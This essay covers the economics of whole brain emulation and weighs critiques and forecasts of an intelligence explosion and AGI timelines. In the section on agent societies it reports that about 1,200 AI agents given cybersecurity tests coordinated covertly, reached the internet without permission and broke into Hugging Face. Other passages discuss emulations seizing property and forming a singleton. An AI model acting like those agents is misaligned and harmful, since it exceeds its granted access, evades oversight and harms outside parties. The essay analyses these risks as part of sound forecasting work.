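Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a small brain, such as a fly's, within three to eight years. A mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons allows for costs up to ten times higher and, for the human brain, delays of 20 to 50 years. AI could speed up the analysis, but tissue would still take time to prepare and neurons months to grow.

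Even then, the first human emulation would probably be a generic human mind without any particular person's memories. Schons expects researchers to fill the gaps by combining data from many brains.

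## If emulations came first: an economy of copied minds

A generic emulation with nobody's memories might be of little use to an employer. Robin Hanson's scenario begins later, when engineers can copy a particular trained person and run the copy for less than that person earns. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, worked out what such copies would do to the labour market, and Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expanded the idea into a book. ("Em" is Hanson's short word for an emulation.)

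Both versions assume that nobody has yet built AI that can do most human jobs. Hanson compares making an emulation to porting a program to a new machine. Programmers who know the language can do this without understanding how the program works. The rest of the scenario is a chain of five steps, and each needs an assumption of its own:

1. A firm can copy a trained worker for the price of the hardware. This assumes that emulations stay sane, keep learning, and may legally make copies.
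2. Competition drives wages down towards the cost of hardware. This assumes that enough emulations will accept low pay, and that they do not band together to keep wages up.
3. Copies of a few hundred or a thousand people do most of the work. This assumes that the best workers can learn many trades, and that scanning further people adds little.
4. Most emulations think about 1,000 times as fast as people do. This assumes that the cost of running one rises only in proportion to its speed.
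5. The economy doubles about once a month. This assumes that factories can duplicate themselves in weeks, and that land, permits and raw materials do not hold them back.

### One lawyer, many copies

Hanson's 1994 example is a contract lawyer who is already an emulation. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind whether she has a duplicate, so she agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. The copy could even start in debt, borrowing the price of its hardware and repaying the loan from its wages. A lawyer who reasons like this will keep making copies until pay falls to the lowest she would accept. A few such lawyers are enough to push pay down that far, provided there are too many of them to agree on a higher price.

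Suppose an hour of legal work sells for $60, and running one emulation costs $6 an hour in hardware and electricity. Suppose also that each doubling of the number of lawyers lowers the price of their work by 20%.

| Number of lawyers, compared with the start | Price of an hour's work | Left after paying for hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $54.00 |
| 10 | $28.60 | $22.60 |
| 100 | $13.60 | $7.60 |
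| 1,000 | $6.50 | $0.50 |

Copying lawyers stops being worthwhile when there are about 1,280 times as many as there were originally. Lawyers as a group then earn about 128 times as much as before, but each earns a tenth of the old wage and spends all of it on hardware. A human lawyer who needed $20 an hour to live would have left the profession when it was about 30 times its original size.

If chip factories can't keep up with demand, wages still converge with hardware costs, but at a higher level. With only enough hardware for ten times as many lawyers, firms would bid the rent up towards $28.60 an hour, and the owners of the chips would collect the difference. If the rent starts above the value of the work, firms have no reason to make copies. That would be the case for a $60-an-hour lawyer if the hardware rented for $40,000 an hour, a middling estimate for current chips.

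Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs. Skilled workers would no longer earn more, because a firm could copy a brilliant worker as cheaply as a dull one. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he infers that firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Governments could prevent this by restricting copying, but he thinks that would take strong worldwide coordination and a lot of surveillance.

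Few people today would work nearly all their waking hours for bare subsistence. But copies of those who would accept it would multiply, and lenders would seek them out because they would be the most likely to repay. Hanson therefore expects emulations to come to value life even when it is hard or short. Emulations that made copies just for the pleasure of having them would run out of money, so selection would favour those that made copies when it was profitable.

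Biological people would lose their wages but could still grow rich, since they would start out owning the land, shares and loans. Hanson advised readers to diversify their savings beforehand, and governments to tax emulations and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology. Anyone without savings or compensation would be poor.

### Clans, speed and growth

The number of people whose copies fill the economy depends on the cost of scanning and how large a head start the earliest emulations get. In 1994 Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might take almost every job. In a later summary for MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, he wrote of "the best few hundred humans". In the book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person.

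Short-lived copies would do most of the work. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of an emulated surgeon who sleeps well once. The hospital saves that rested state, runs a copy until it tires, deletes it, and starts another, so the surgeon never has to sleep again. Hanson reckons that this would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though deleting a copy also deletes whatever it has learned.

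If costs rise only in proportion to speed, a fast emulation costs no more per hour of thought than a slow one, and it finishes sooner. At 1,000 times human speed, emulations would need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to hold a normal conversation. Current chips could probably run emulations at about five times human speed, so reaching 1,000 times would require very different hardware.

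Hanson's main reason for expecting fast growth is that factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, not that the workers would think fast. He cites a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, the printer could copy itself in about a week, and if they took ten times as long, in about five weeks. He combines this with the historical jumps in growth from foraging to farming to industry and settles on a doubling time of one month, which would make the economy grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

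A 3D printer is a poor proxy for a chip factory, and this economy would need chips most. The wage step is much easier to defend, since it requires hardware to be cheap but not to multiply every month.

### Can present-day economics describe it?

Bryan Caplan accepts emulation for the sake of argument and disputes most of what follows. In a list of criticisms on Econlib (2016), he calls the prediction that the economy would double monthly Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning rules alone could prevent it, as could a shortage of some resource or any crucial task that emulations did badly. Hanson replies that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a country might remove the obstacles if fast growth would let it dominate the world. Caplan answers, in an exchange on Econlib (2016), that the faster an economy grows, the more obstacles it meets. He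 predicts that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him. In a third post on Econlib (2016), he says the world economy will never double even in a year, which is a much bolder claim than his argument supports. Yudkowsky asks in the comments which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in that time.

Caplan also thinks employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. Hanson agrees about the workaholics, but expects most emulations to be married and religious as well, because such people are more productive today. This inference is weak, because a correlation among ordinary workers may not hold among a thousand people whom employers have picked from billions and who live in conditions no worker has experienced.

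The two economists also disagree about whether emulations would be treated cruelly. Hanson argues that threats of pain motivate people only in routine physical work, and that low wages would leave little profit in owning slaves. Caplan replies that the evidence comes from workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. Hanson's point about profit is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if coercion made emulations work harder for the same hardware rent, competition would favour the firms that used it.

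Caplan's last worry is that emulations might seize biological humans' property. If each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of doing so, and about a hundred generations passed in a calendar year, the chance of a seizure within that year would be about 40%. Hanson had argued in 1994 that short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but don't, partly because another group might be next and partly because they have tall friends. For the same reason, he wanted emulations to live and trade among ordinary people, and he thought treating emulations as property was especially unwise. He tells Caplan that he was offering "a reasonable hope" and can say little about what happens after the first year or two.

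In his review on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander doubts Hanson's assumption that competition would produce efficient institutions, such as the prediction markets Hanson has long promoted. In 1900 the engineer John Watkins similarly assumed that spelling would become more efficient, and predicted that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. Hanson makes modest claims for his analysis, which he expects to be useful in at least 30% of futures that meet his main assumptions and at least 10% of all futures. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he claims more expertise on what would happen if cheap emulations were the next great change than on whether they will be.

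Human social science would also stop applying if engineers could redesign emulated minds. Hanson assumes engineers could make only modest improvements, at most doubling IQ, because brains are hard to understand. A reviewer on Bayesian Investor calls his reasons somewhat plausible but expects them to convince few sceptics.

### Could a clan become a single organism?

Hanson's clans compete and trade under contract. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that some groups would become far more united than that. Carl Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The argument has four steps:

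1. A group that can freely copy and delete its members gets much more done. It can save an emulation at its most productive moment and use a fresh copy for every short task, which might multiply output severalfold. It can also train a million copies in different ways, keep the best, and delete the rest.
2. Emulations that fear deletion would resist this, and members of a superorganism would not.
3. When wages barely cover hardware, even a modest advantage lets a group outbid its competitors for the hardware they need to exist.
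4. Superorganisms therefore come to dominate any unregulated market.

Some people might already accept deletion on these terms. Shulman cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death. A few people of either kind would be enough, since their emulations could be copied.

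Shulman thinks this would make a singleton easier to form. A ruler could staff an army and police force with copies of one trusted mind, and replace each copy before its loyalties had time to change. A country of superorganisms might also take risks in war that no other country would. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary citizens would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies it could soon replace.

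Rival superorganisms might also agree to form a singleton. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would search every country for forbidden weapons. The teams would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so they could not take home any secrets they had learned. Shulman thinks emulations would have a strong motive for such a treaty, because unlimited competition could force all of them to adopt risky changes to their minds.

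Hanson expects many competing clans instead. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that successful organisms and organisations share values closely at small scales, such as a brain or a team, but much less at large ones, such as a species or a nation. Copies that did different jobs would learn different things, and it might be impossible to merge their minds again. A clan that kept returning to one central version would be fairly good at everything but worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also thinks contracts could provide most of the gains. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware.

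This is a good reply to the claim that one superorganism would outcompete all others. Hanson's scenario already includes the deletion of short-lived copies, so a group would need some further advantage to take over every trade. But he does not answer the point about inspection teams, whose members would only need to share a wish to enforce the treaty. Such teams seem the more plausible route from emulations to a singleton, if each side could be sure that nobody had tampered with them.

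### Which part is finished last

How sudden the change would be depends largely on which of scanning, neuroscience and computing power is ready last. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 possible futures. Each run used random values for the amount of detail an emulation needs, the computing budget (between $1 million and $1 billion), the future price of computing, and the time scanning and neuroscience would take.

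| Finished last | Share of runs | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | Plenty of warning from animal emulations, then a few expensive human ones |
| Neuroscience | 35% | A sudden breakthrough, possibly after years of apparent stagnation |
| Scanning | 8% | Perhaps many copies of very few people |

If computing power is the last technology needed for emulation to arrive, $1 million buys at most one emulation. If it has been ready for years, the same money could buy thousands, or billions in extreme runs. Sandberg considers one emulation per $1 million roughly competitive with a human worker, so getting thousands or billions for that price could transform the economy almost at once.

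In runs where emulation arrived, the median arrival date was 2064. But the results depend heavily on how Sandberg extrapolated the price of computing. With an older set of price data, neuroscience was the last to arrive in 51% of runs. Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that in an earlier version of the model, computing costs soon hit a floor and stayed there forever. Sandberg's later version includes an alternative with no floor but a slower long-term trend, which moves the median to 2115 and makes computing power nearly always the last to arrive. Sandberg warns that the inputs are largely guesses.

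Neuroscience or scanning now looks more likely than computing power to be the last technology ready. If five parts per neuron are enough detail, existing chips could already run a few thousand emulations, while nobody has a good model of a worm. If the price of computing halves every two years, the cost of running one emulation would fall from $40,000 an hour to about $20 by 2048, around when Schons expects the first human emulation. Emulations would then be cheaper than many workers from the start. If they need far more detail, computing power would be the last technology ready.

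Hanson argued in 1994 that delaying emulation would make the change more sudden, because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. The change would also be more unequal, since the first few people to be copied could multiply and gain experience so quickly that latecomers never caught up. He therefore wanted to speed the technology up. Peter Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it arrived early, and added that it would be much more dangerous if computing power was easy to steal.

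### AI will probably arrive first

Hanson expected AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. One reason, which he described in a talk on *The Age of Em*, was that he had asked people who had worked in AI for at least 20 years how far their field had come in that time. They typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability, which implies that reaching it would take two to four centuries in total. His forecast looks badly wrong now that AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies.

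Even with help from superintelligent AI, emulating a human would probably take at least a year. The AI could design experiments and trace neurons almost instantly, but each batch of lab-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature. Researchers would then want to test the whole process on mice, because they could scan each human brain only once. Preparing the human tissue takes several more weeks. Six months might be enough if everything worked the first time and funding were unlimited.

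The emulations would then compete with AI. At current prices, an hour of an emulation's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a highly paid professional's. The chips needed for one emulation could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. Hanson's wage argument would still apply, but firms would copy AI instead of emulations, which would be too expensive for most jobs.

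Several things could change the order:

- AI progress might stall for decades before AI could do most human jobs.
- Governments might stop the development of advanced AI, allow emulation research to continue, and keep the ban in place long enough.
- Emulation might attract the hundreds of billions of dollars that AI now does. This alone would probably not be enough, since money cannot make neurons mature faster.
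- A much simpler model of the brain might turn out to be accurate, which would make emulations far cheaper to run but would not remove the need for a scan.

### Whether to fund emulation

Some people concerned about AI have wanted emulation to come first because human minds are more familiar than artificial ones. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, presented emulations as a possible way to build safe AI, though "not a stable resting point". Society could copy researchers it already trusted and run them faster. Shulman's paper recommends selecting and testing the first emulations for benevolence, before competition selects for other traits.

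Opponents reply that a project would learn to imitate parts of the brain long before it could copy a whole person. AI developers could use a good account of how neurons learn before the rest of the emulation was finished. Most projects would probably stall halfway, and might therefore speed up brain-like AI without ever producing a human mind. Pressure on researchers to fill gaps with machine learning makes this worse, since the result could be capable without being very human. Even a nearly complete emulation might behave like someone who was drunk or insane.

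Other sceptics think funding emulation would achieve little. Few of the main advances in machine learning since 2010 came from neuroscience. By one rough calculation, spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. It would bring emulation itself forward by only a week or two, because a later AI could redo most of the work.

These objections rest on different views of AI. If language models lead to superintelligence, brain research probably has little to add, and the main cost is wasted money. If Steven Byrnes is right that superintelligence will learn more as a brain does, knowledge of the brain's learning rules could be very dangerous. A funder could try to avoid this danger by paying only for wiring maps, which reveal much less about learning. But an emulated researcher who couldn't learn would be no help with AI safety, so somebody would eventually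 have to work out the learning rules too.

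## Objections to the idea of intelligence and to the forecasts

Most of the objections so far concern a single mechanism, such as a shortage of chips or the length of a training run. Some critics doubt more broadly that machine intelligence is the kind of thing that could explode, and others doubt that anyone can predict when it would.

### Thorstad's burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has shown an intelligence explosion to be likely. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI might approach the human level. The argument is about growth:

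1. The singularity hypothesis is that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude.
2. Growth of this kind is very unusual, and fast growth tends to slow down, so the hypothesis starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence.
3. There are specific reasons to expect a slowdown. Ideas get harder to find, one bottleneck can hold up everything else, physical resources run short, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.
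4. The best-known arguments for the hypothesis do not provide strong evidence.
5. So the hypothesis deserves little confidence.

World population illustrates the second premise. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to past growth and calculated that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad treats Good's few sentences mainly as a statement of the hypothesis and looks to the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom for evidence. Chalmers argued in 2010 that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who differed only slightly from an average person but could design a computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still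 available, can't show that the proportion would hold through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

Thorstad accepts Bostrom's point that more hardware and more reading would improve AI, but sees no reason why they would lead to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might be enough, but Thorstad says this only restates the hope. Bostrom's equation for explosive growth assumed that constant effort had doubled computers' capacity every 18 months, but the research effort needed to keep chips improving at that pace rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

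### What the growth models answer

Thorstad warns that even slightly diminishing returns would greatly slow progress over many rounds. That is true for a team of fixed size, but an automated workforce would grow as its software improved. Suppose r is 1.25 and there is no duplicated effort. After ten doublings of software quality, a team of the original size would improve the software 256 times more slowly than at first. But the same chips could now run 1,024 times as many automated researchers, so progress would be four times as fast as at first. Diminishing returns alone therefore cannot rule out an intelligence explosion. The central estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use are all above 1.

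This is the best reply to Thorstad because it accepts the premise about ideas and replaces a general suspicion with a number that researchers can measure. It doesn't show that r would stay above 1, or that chips and training runs would not limit progress. Ord also points out that these models show an explosion in the efficiency of AI, which makes it a "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence. He regards the models as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming cleverer. But having a thousand times as many researchers is different from having one who is a thousand times as intelligent, and it is unclear what the latter would mean.

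Many forecasters also now make a weaker claim than the one Thorstad rejects. Chalmers had in mind a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress in months or less. That could happen, and be very dangerous, without producing a machine close to the one Chalmers described. Thorstad sets aside some weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration.

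Thorstad challenged advocates to name a measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and wrote that no plausible one had appeared. METR's time horizons are now such a measure, having grown exponentially since 2023 at a rate that would multiply them a thousandfold in under four years. They cover a narrow range of tasks, mostly in software, so they don't show that intelligence in general has grown as fast. Thorstad's main claim, that such growth will not last through many orders of magnitude, remains untested. If it is right, a singleton is also less likely, because rivals and governments would have more time to respond.

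### Chollet's octopus

François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, criticized the idea of intelligence behind the intelligence explosion hypothesis in a 2017 essay. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes much of the essay and gives Yudkowsky's answers.

Chollet argued that all intelligence is specialised. By the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. People also depend on their culture, and children who grow up in the wild never fully acquire language. Chollet concluded that improving an AI's "brain" alone would achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not make a factory produce more. He added that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world, and that no single AI could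 build a better AI, because building one takes a whole civilisation.

Yudkowsky replied that the theorem averages over all possible worlds, most of which have no patterns to learn, while the real one has many. Consider three ways of predicting a coin. One always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Another follows a rule of Laplace's:

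chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

Laplace's rule starts with no information about a coin, but it can estimate any coin's bias within a few hundred flips. A person can also notice a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, which the rule would miss. Some predictors work in far more situations than others, though none is best in every conceivable world.

On culture, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days without using human games and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He argued that human IQs span a tiny range, and that the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets did not show that nobody could. He also thought that brains probably were a bottleneck. If AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast, he would expect progress to speed up perhaps 50-fold, because slow experiments would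 limit the gain.

Developments since then have weakened parts of both positions. Chollet described the AI of 2017 as "hyper specialized", which was fair then, but today's language models are far more general, even though they have no bodies. He was right that culture matters, since these models learned from human writing. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a general AI could not teach itself to reason from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go, but no developer has built such an AI. Still, language models absorbed human writing in months, so their dependence on culture did little to slow them down.

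Chollet claimed that an AI could no more develop a better AI than any one of us could. That claim, too, looks weaker now that AI does a growing share of Anthropic's research, though it does so inside a company with thousands of people and a vast supply of chips, much as Chollet expected. In *François Chollet*, an AI Podcast interview, he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said that improving one part of a system turns another into the bottleneck. That is a good reason to look for bottlenecks, but it doesn't show how much faster AI research could get before reaching one.

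### A society instead of a single mind

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), published in *Science*, accepts that intelligence is collective but still predicts an explosion. It argues that every earlier leap came from a new way of thinking together. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing made possible bureaucracies in which a Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding the economy that depended on them. The article predicts that the next leap will come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and calls the picture of one gigantic mind "almost certainly wrong".

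Evans and colleagues draw their main evidence from inside individual models. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, its written reasoning begins to resemble a debate, with the model questioning and checking its ideas from different points of view. Encouraging such debates makes the answers more accurate. Evans and colleagues conclude that governments should put more effort into institutions for AI agents and less into preventing a single superintelligence that may never exist. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination.

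AI work in late 2026 looks more like many agents working together than a lone mind improving itself. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. But one company ran them all. A debate within a model is weak evidence that power will be spread among many owners, and lessons from the history of human groups may not apply to thousands of copies of the same model.

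A society of agents can also be dangerous in the way people fear a single mind would be. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yudkowsky had anticipated this point in MIRI's 2017 reply, where he wrote that if a hundred agents pursue a goal coherently, it matters little to outsiders that there are a hundred of them.

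Larger groups are not always smarter. Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated online with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes this to the slowness of human speech, a limit that AI agents might largely avoid.

Evans and colleagues also deny that intelligence is a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that even very capable AI will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that a high IQ score does not guarantee ability elsewhere. AI can settle famous problems in mathematics but still falls short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, which fits this view. The view is a good objection to the word "superintelligence" but a weaker one to the feedback loop, which only requires AI to be good at AI research.

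### Testing a scenario before it happens

Nobody can check beforehand whether an intelligence explosion would end in a machine far beyond human understanding. But the growth models include claims about the present, such as whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that it is not. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the share of research contributions that AI produces and how fast algorithms improve, in order to detect the start of an explosion.

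Tracking both AI's share of the research and the pace of progress would test the critics' claim about bottlenecks fairly well. If AI did nearly all of the research and progress was still only about twice as fast as before, the critics would be right. If the pace kept rising with AI's share, the bottlenecks would at least be further away than they think.

People may still disagree about what the measurements mean. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small survey in which eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at prediction, said what they would expect after various hypothetical test results. METR ran the survey because people had disagreed widely about the consequences of AI's research ability even when they had good measurements of it.

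### The record of *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), can be checked in this way. It describes a takeoff in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were later.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that its AI 2027 scenario had made for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on a standard programming test was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead, but the real lead among American companies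 seemed to be two months at most.

Their forecasts have moved a lot. During 2025 they pushed their dates back, towards those of the more cautious forecasters at FutureSearch. Then Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.)

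The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's contribution to the speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They now expect AI to be able to replace all of a company's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

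The forecasters' model failed a test because it predicted slower progress than METR measured. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, and half of those reach the milestone by February 2027. But they had thought these futures very unlikely three months earlier, and a model that fits the evidence only after such filtering deserves little trust. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. METR's estimate is also very uncertain.

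Other forecasters' dates have shifted in the same way. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, nearly everyone who changed their AGI dates in 2025 moved them later, and everyone who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

### Too slow on ability, too fast on jobs

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares several groups' predictions with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic.

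The worst forecasting errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July.

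AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show that AI forecasts tend to be too early. By September, it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four of them as missed, all for being too early. Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton had expected it to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. But the site picks the most publicized predictions, which are not a fair sample. One of the misses was also close. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, and Anthropic itself was not far short of that by May 2026.

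The two forecasting records are fairly consistent with each other. People have mostly underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests and in mathematics, and those who made bold predictions about jobs expected change too soon. Todd notes that most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

### Twenty years apart

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, will arrive still differ by decades. The broadest recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, another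 co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do the kinds of thinking a typical person can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Panel's superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
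| Panel's experts | The same | Median 2050 |

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Without this assumption the dates are even later, and the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

Definitions explain part of the gap. The panel's AGI must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation, for no more than five times what a person would cost. More than half the panel must also agree that it exists. Failure in a single profession would delay it. Legg's milestone is much easier to reach. The panel also gave an even chance that by 2030, twenty years before its date for AGI, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

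Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement between forecasts. Hassabis has a stricter standard than Legg and has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 could derive general relativity, yet he gives a similar date. Lifland and colleagues' milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's, yet they give it a 35–65% chance of being reached before 2028, while the panel's answers imply a chance well below 20%.

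Some of the remaining difference may come from timing. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the results in mathematics and METR's estimate for Anthropic. Its experts expected the best time horizon at 80% reliability to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but before the survey closed, METR had already measured one of 3.1 hours. Legg and Hassabis also work for a company that sells AI. The rest looks like a disagreement about whether AI that is very good at research would soon become good at everything else.
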